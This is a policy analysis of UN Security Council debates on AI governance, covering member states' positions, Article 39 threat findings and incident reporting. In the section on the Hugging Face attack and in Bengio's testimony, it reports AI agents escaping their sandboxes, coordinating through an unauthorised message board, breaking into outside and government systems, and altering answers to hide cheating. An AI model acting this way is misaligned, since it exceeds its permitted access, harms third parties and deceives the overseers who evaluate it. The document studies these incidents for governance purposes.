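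Much of what China says about AI in the Council is directed at the United States. Zhang complained in 2023 about developed countries that formed "exclusive small clubs" and obstructed the technological progress of others. His successor, Fu Cong, said in 2024 that AI was not a cake for a small group to divide. In 2025, Ma criticised "high fences around a small yard", echoing the phrase American officials had used for their export controls on advanced technology. The complaint appeals to developing countries that fear being left behind, but China also has its own interest in ending those controls.

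In September 2026, according to The News International, Fu warned against major powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and said the technology should remain "a shared asset for all humanity". He called for more cooperation on open-source AI and for companies to accept public regulation and oversight. These themes were close to those of 2023. Open-source cooperation would spread access to AI, but would also make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities from the terrorists Ma had worried about.

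### Russia

Russia has always opposed giving the Council a role, but its reasons have changed. At the first debate its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether AI had any real connection to peace and security. He said that Britain's concept note contained no concrete arguments for such a connection and only listed technological trends that could apply to any field. He also said that scientists first had to determine what the risks were and how large, which would probably take years.

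Polyanskiy had also asked an AI system whether AI was a threat to international peace. He read out its answer and then said that AI agreed with him that the connection was "somewhat artificial". But the answer listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, which seems to support Britain's case more than his own.

By September 2025, Russia had accepted much of what it had earlier doubted. Its representative said AI could affect the stability of the entire system of international relations, and that a race to develop it without enough attention to safety could, like the arms race, endanger humanity's future. Russia still questioned how such a general topic fitted the Council's mandate, but its main objections now concerned who would make the rules.

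One concern was that Western states were overrepresented in the Council and might use it to impose standards that protected their technological lead. Russia's veto weakens this argument considerably, but Western states and their partners can still decide what the Council discusses. The United Kingdom, the United States, the Republic of Korea and France called all four of its formal meetings on AI itself.

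Russia also argued at each of the first three meetings that the Council would duplicate the work of specialist bodies open to many more states. It named the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, the UN Disarmament Commission and the Assembly's talks on information security. Russia acknowledged that the first two had not yet agreed even on basic terms and took this as a reason for the Council to stay out, though a supporter of Council action could take it as a reason for the Council to step in.

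Russia does not object to UN work on AI in general. In 2025 it asked other members not to apply its view of the Council to the whole organisation, and welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. But it wants governments to keep control. In 2023 Polyanskiy opposed any supranational body to oversee AI and said no country should impose its rules beyond its borders. He also accused American intelligence services of interfering in technology companies. In 2024 Ambassador Vassily Nebenzia complained that the United States wrote rules for others and exempted itself, citing the US blacklisting of four more Russian technology companies eight days before the meeting.

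The News International reported neither Russia's statement nor Britain's from the September 2026 meeting.

### The reversal of the United States

The United States at first cautiously supported Council involvement. In July 2023 its representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said the Council already had experience with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. He welcomed further discussion of "when and how to take action" if governments or armed groups misused AI to undermine peace.

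Secretary of State Antony Blinken was much more ambitious at the meeting he chaired in December 2024. He said the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and now had to adapt to AI. He called on members to use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". No other permanent member had mentioned enforcement by the Council. But Blinken had about a month left in office, and he did not propose a text committing the next administration.

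Nine months later Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He argued that broad regulation would concentrate power, stifle innovation and make governments more likely to use AI for tyranny and conquest. He said a better future depended on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and independent nations. He dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation that held back progress.

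His concern about concentrated power is reasonable, since a world regulator could make bad rules that no country could escape. But it is a weaker objection to limited steps such as Slovenia's regular briefings, which would not have given any international body control over AI.

Kratsios accepted that AI mattered for security and said improper uses could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states. His solution was for allies and trading partners to build their AI systems with American technology, which the administration planned to export as complete packages. This was unlikely to reassure the governments that had complained about dependence that afternoon.

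Kratsios maintained this position in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. He told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported, and his warning covered other forums too. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times. Trump also said the country would watch AI closely and try to keep its lead safely.

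The US administration was still willing to make its own agreements. The Center on International Cooperation included a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents in its list of developments around the General Assembly that week. The two governments could evidently cooperate on a specific danger while taking opposite positions on global rules in the Council.

### What nearly all members shared

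Members came closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use them, and both Blinken and Fu cited this at the Council's meeting the next month. Brazil, Ecuador and Sierra Leone also raised the danger of linking AI to nuclear weapons.

Nearly every government also said that people must remain responsible for the use of force and that existing international law applies to AI, but there were differences. Russia said that AI must never dominate human beings, a broader and vaguer principle than human control over weapons. In 2023 the United States promoted a declaration that military AI should comply with international law and be accountable to a human chain of command, but in September 2025 Kratsios mentioned only the protections in American law.

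Members also meant different things by human control. An officer in the chain of command might still be accountable for a weapon that chose its own targets. In 2023 Malta wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons that use AI, and Ecuador wanted to ban those that people could not sufficiently control. Algeria called for a binding framework on military AI in 2024. France supported an eventual international instrument but said in 2025 that the Geneva talks must continue beyond 2026, the year by which Guterres wanted a treaty. Russia considered it premature even to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

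At the first debate, China, Britain and the United States all raised the misuse of AI by terrorists or other non-state groups. In September 2026 members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, their first in five years, but the talks on it had been tense, according to Global Issues, partly over what the text should say about new technology.

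## Whether AI threatens peace, which body should deal with it, and what the Council can do

### Is AI a threat to the peace?

The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Article 39 leaves that judgement to the Council, whose members have interpreted the term broadly. In September 2014 they determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace and security, although nobody had started it deliberately. A danger from AI could therefore qualify even if no government or armed group intended it, provided that at least nine members considered it serious enough and no permanent member vetoed the finding.

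When Russia and Brazil voiced their doubts in July 2023, the experts who briefed the Council could offer mostly predictions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried about misuse and unpredictability. He said an AI system that helps people understand biology might also help someone make a biological weapon. He compared AI development to building engines without understanding combustion, because developers could release a system with subtle faults they had not found. According to the UN Security Council record, he also said there were no standards or even best practices for testing the most advanced systems for misuse and safety, which meant that governments knew less about these systems than the companies they were supposed to hold accountable.

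Clark gave no example of AI having endangered international peace. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went further, saying both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, but he too was talking about what might happen. Mozambique said states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk, which was a sensible position given how little anyone knew.

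The next briefers were less worried. In December 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he argued that existing systems had no persistent memory and could not really reason or plan. He expected later systems to surpass human intellect but to stay under control, because guardrails would shape their behaviour. He also asked governments not to hinder open-source models, which Meta was distributing. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University was more cautious. She said researchers had identified risks such as disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems but still knew too little about their scale, and she proposed a multilateral research institute.

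LeCun's description of AI's limits soon went out of date. In September 2025 Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years if trends continued. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. He named three risks to peace: a few companies or countries could gain too much power, criminals or terrorists could misuse AI, and people could lose control of it. He said scientists still did not know how to build AI that would always follow instructions, so governments should prepare for the worst outcomes even if they were unlikely.

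Yejin Choi, also of Stanford, argued in her briefing at that meeting for smaller models that more countries could afford to build and that worked well in more languages. According to the UN Security Council transcript, she asked for public money for research and shared computing power. She made a good case for investment, but it has little to do with Article 39, under which the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace.

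In September 2026 Bengio told the Council that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said. He also told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" (Reuters, 2026, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

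Two heads of AI companies largely agreed with him. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). Executives have mixed motives for such warnings, which also advertise how powerful their products are. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

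Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more sceptical of the alarm, even though his company had suffered the best-known attack. He warned against science-fiction imagery and against describing AI as if it were human. Xinhua reported that he saw the biggest risk as the "asymmetry of powerful AI", both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Delangue favoured more open-source AI, which is his company's business, but he had no obvious reason to play down an attack on the company.

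The clearest cases of deaths involving AI come from war. Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology at the University of Michigan, told the reporters Borenstein and Peltz that in August a Russian drone had chosen its own target and killed three Ukrainians. The reporters wrote only that the drone had seemingly used AI. The Council would hardly need a new theory of AI to call such a killing part of a breach of the peace, but Russia can veto any finding about the war.

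### The attack on Hugging Face

Article 39 is harder to apply when nobody is at war. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc. The UN's Scientific Panel published an account of how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

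Other cases suggest that such incidents have happened repeatedly and at more than one company. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached outside systems during similar tests. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council's September meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

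The July attack alone is a weak case for finding a threat to the peace under Article 39. Nothing in the article excludes harm that one company's software does to another company, but both companies are American, the known damage was to computer systems, and American courts and regulators can deal with it. The Australian case is stronger because it involved a foreign government's records, but one intrusion into a statistics database is far less serious than what the Council has usually treated as a threat to the peace.

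A better argument is that the attack was evidence of a wider danger. The Council reasoned this way in resolution 1540, which it adopted before any terrorist group had attacked with a nuclear weapon. It could similarly find that AI agents capable of escaping their developers' control threaten peace wherever companies build them. The July attack supports that claim fairly well, since the agents escaped, worked together and kept going for days. It provides much less evidence about biological weapons, for which the Council still had mainly the experts' warnings.

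It would be difficult to hold the United States responsible. Under international law, a government is generally responsible for what a private company does only if it directed or controlled the company's actions, and there is no sign that the US government directed OpenAI's evaluation. But governments also have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states, as the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case in 1949. The United States now knows that such agents can escape, so a foreign government would have a stronger complaint after another serious attack.

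The Center on International Cooperation pointed out that the Council's methods assume culprits can be identified, whereas AI often makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Everyone knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, but a government that used agents to attack a rival would have good reason to deny it or to blame an accident at a company.

The Council could require all governments to make AI companies test agents in secure environments and report any that escape. It could also tell governments to freeze a company's assets, as it already does with companies on its sanctions lists. Both measures would require an Article 39 finding and the consent of the United States. Kratsios said at the September meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with new global governance.

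The Charter also lets the Council investigate a situation that might cause international friction, or recommend a solution, without first finding a threat to the peace. Investigating AI agents that reached a foreign government's systems would be a proportionate response, although a permanent member could normally veto the investigation too.

AI can plausibly create a threat to the peace, but the attack on Hugging Face did not amount to one by itself. The case would be much stronger if an escape shut down hospitals or power supplies in several countries, or if there were good evidence that a model had helped a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Members could agree beforehand on what sort of incident would qualify, so that they would not have to argue about the law during an emergency.

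### Would the Council duplicate the General Assembly's work?

Several forums already deal with parts of the subject:

| Forum | Who takes part | Its work on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Assesses evidence | Non-military AI only; cannot give orders |
| Global Dialogue | All states | Discusses rules each year | Non-military AI only; cannot give orders |
| General Assembly talks on military AI | All states | Discuss AI in the armed forces | Can only recommend |
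| Global Mechanism on cybersecurity | All states | Covers cyber threats, which AI can make worse | AI is not its main subject |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | States in the conventional weapons treaty | Discuss possible limits on such weapons | Any participating state can block agreement |

The Stimson Center noted that the Assembly created the cybersecurity mechanism in 2025 as a permanent replacement for a series of temporary groups. The Assembly has also established recurring talks on AI in the military domain. Guterres had asked for a dedicated process on military AI in September 2025, when he told the Council about his report to the Assembly.

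The Council's general debates do overlap with the work of the Scientific Panel, which also covers much of what Bengio told members about the state of the science. But France reduced the duplication by inviting him as the panel's co-chair, so that the Council could use the panel's work without repeating it. The panel had published its brief on the July attack as the General Assembly opened, about two months after the attack, which is quick for a UN body.

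The objection applies most strongly to having the Council write general standards, such as the common measures of AI capabilities that Altman requested. Bengio wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design and, according to Stanciuc, a licensing system for frontier AI. These proposals would affect every country and require years of technical work. States can develop the standards through the Global Dialogue, with advice from the panel, and national regulators would have to issue the licences.

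Some governments are also looking outside the UN. According to Borenstein and Peltz, Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the Council that his country would make AI safety central to the G20's discussions in 2027, when it leads that group of large economies. He wanted a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States and China, but not most of the developing countries that had complained to the Council about exclusion.

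About 100 countries tried and failed in November 2026 to begin negotiations in Geneva on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Global Issues. Council members therefore have less reason to leave the issue to the Geneva talks. But the Council would not necessarily do better. Although only five states can veto its resolutions, whereas any participant can block agreement in Geneva, one of the five is Russia, which resists new rules on AI weapons.

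Only the Council can impose UN sanctions that bind all states, tell its own sanctions monitors to look for AI-assisted evasion, or change the mandate of a peacekeeping mission it created. If a company's AI agents accidentally attacked a foreign government, the Scientific Panel could explain what happened but could not make the company disclose its records.

Asking whether the Assembly could do the job itself would settle most disputes about duplication. The Assembly could develop testing standards, for example, but it would take a treaty or a Council decision to oblige every state to stop companies from helping terrorists make biological weapons. Amodei proposed that countries begin with narrow agreements that all could support, including a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. For terrorist groups, resolution 1540 already gives the Council much of what it needs. The Council could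 ask the committee that oversees the resolution how governments are applying their laws to AI models, without creating a new body or claiming authority over AI in general.

Incident reporting could involve both bodies. All four briefers in September 2026 wanted some form of it. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman asked for rapid reporting and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share warnings. Amodei wanted countries to notify one another of incidents important to global security. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

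The Assembly is the better place to agree on definitions, because every state would have to use them. The Council would be a natural place to send reports of incidents that could cause a conflict. The narrow deal between the United States and China suggests that neither objects to notification in principle. Sharing full traces would be much harder, because these could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses.

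### What the Council has produced

Council members have agreed on very little in writing about AI. The Center on International Cooperation's September 2026 review of the Council's record mentioned repeated debates, statements and expert warnings, but no resolution. Reports of the French and Latvian meetings that autumn do not mention one either.

The most recent text that all 15 members accepted is the presidential statement on terrorism of 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States. Members expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, especially the internet and drones. They also recognised that technology could help counter terrorism and said states needed to cooperate. But Xinhua's summary of the statement, *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), does not mention AI.

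Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* gives a different account, quoting a unanimous "press statement" of the same day that called for an effective system to counter terrorists' use of AI, satellites and social media. It is unclear whether the two reports describe the same text. Even the stronger wording would cover only terrorists' use of AI, not a company losing control of its own agents.

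On 31 December 2025, Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a statement on AI itself, but only on behalf of the four of them. They recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate", meaning that they would keep considering the subject. They called AI an "enabler" of cyber and information threats and said that its use must comply with humanitarian and human rights law.

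France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia took no position on who should govern AI. The Stimson Center argued that this ambiguity let interested members monitor the risks without a fight over jurisdiction. That is fair, but it also shows how little the four could ask for. Slovenia has since left the Council, and when the terms of Denmark and Greece end at the close of 2026, only France will remain.

Yi Zeng proposed a working group in July 2023 because he thought experts could meet more flexibly than ambassadors, agree more easily on scientific questions, and then help members make decisions. The informal expert group that began work in November 2026 covers technology more broadly, and nothing public connects it to Yi's proposal.

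An informal group on AI might work like the one several Council members formed on climate and security in 2020. That group let them keep working on a subject that others did not want on the agenda, but the disagreement remained. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution on climate and security that 12 members had supported.

### Using the tools the Council already has

The Center on International Cooperation gave the fullest account of why the Council was badly prepared for AI. It identified five gaps:

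- Members have no regular access to technical experts on the risks of AI.
- They do not consistently consider AI when they deal with particular countries.
- The Council's existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- Members have not worked out how AI bears on the finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and the monitoring of sanctions.

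The new expert group could help with the first gap if it invites scientists regularly. The private dialogue of 2 September 2026, on practical uses of AI, addressed the last one. The other three are harder to close because members must apply what they learn to actual disputes, in which they often support opposing sides.

The center considered both a new subsidiary body and a permanent agenda item unrealistic because the permanent members were divided. The September meeting two weeks later supported that judgement. France wanted states to make rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, while the United States rejected new global structures. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language service, Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls and that international dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus.

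The center therefore proposed that the Council adapt its existing tools. Members could hold recurring briefings on AI, include AI risks in their analysis of particular countries, and ask existing expert bodies to monitor violations that involve technology. The center also said members should clarify how AI relates to Article 39 of the UN Charter.

These proposals differ widely in how much agreement they need. Briefings need the least, since a willing Council president can arrange one. Adding AI to discussions of particular countries takes little more than interested members and good information from the Secretariat.

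A veto can end expert monitoring. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended the panel's work. Other monitoring groups also depend on the Council to renew their mandates, and asking them to investigate AI could make renewal harder.

Clarifying Article 39 may need as much agreement as creating the new body, which the center considered unrealistic. If the Council tried to define an AI-related threat in a resolution, the United States could object that this was a step towards global governance, and Russia could object that it took decisions away from national governments. Members could make more progress by discussing specific cases in the expert group, starting with the escape in July and the access to Australia's health database. They could compare what each government would have wanted the Council to do without first agreeing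 on a definition.
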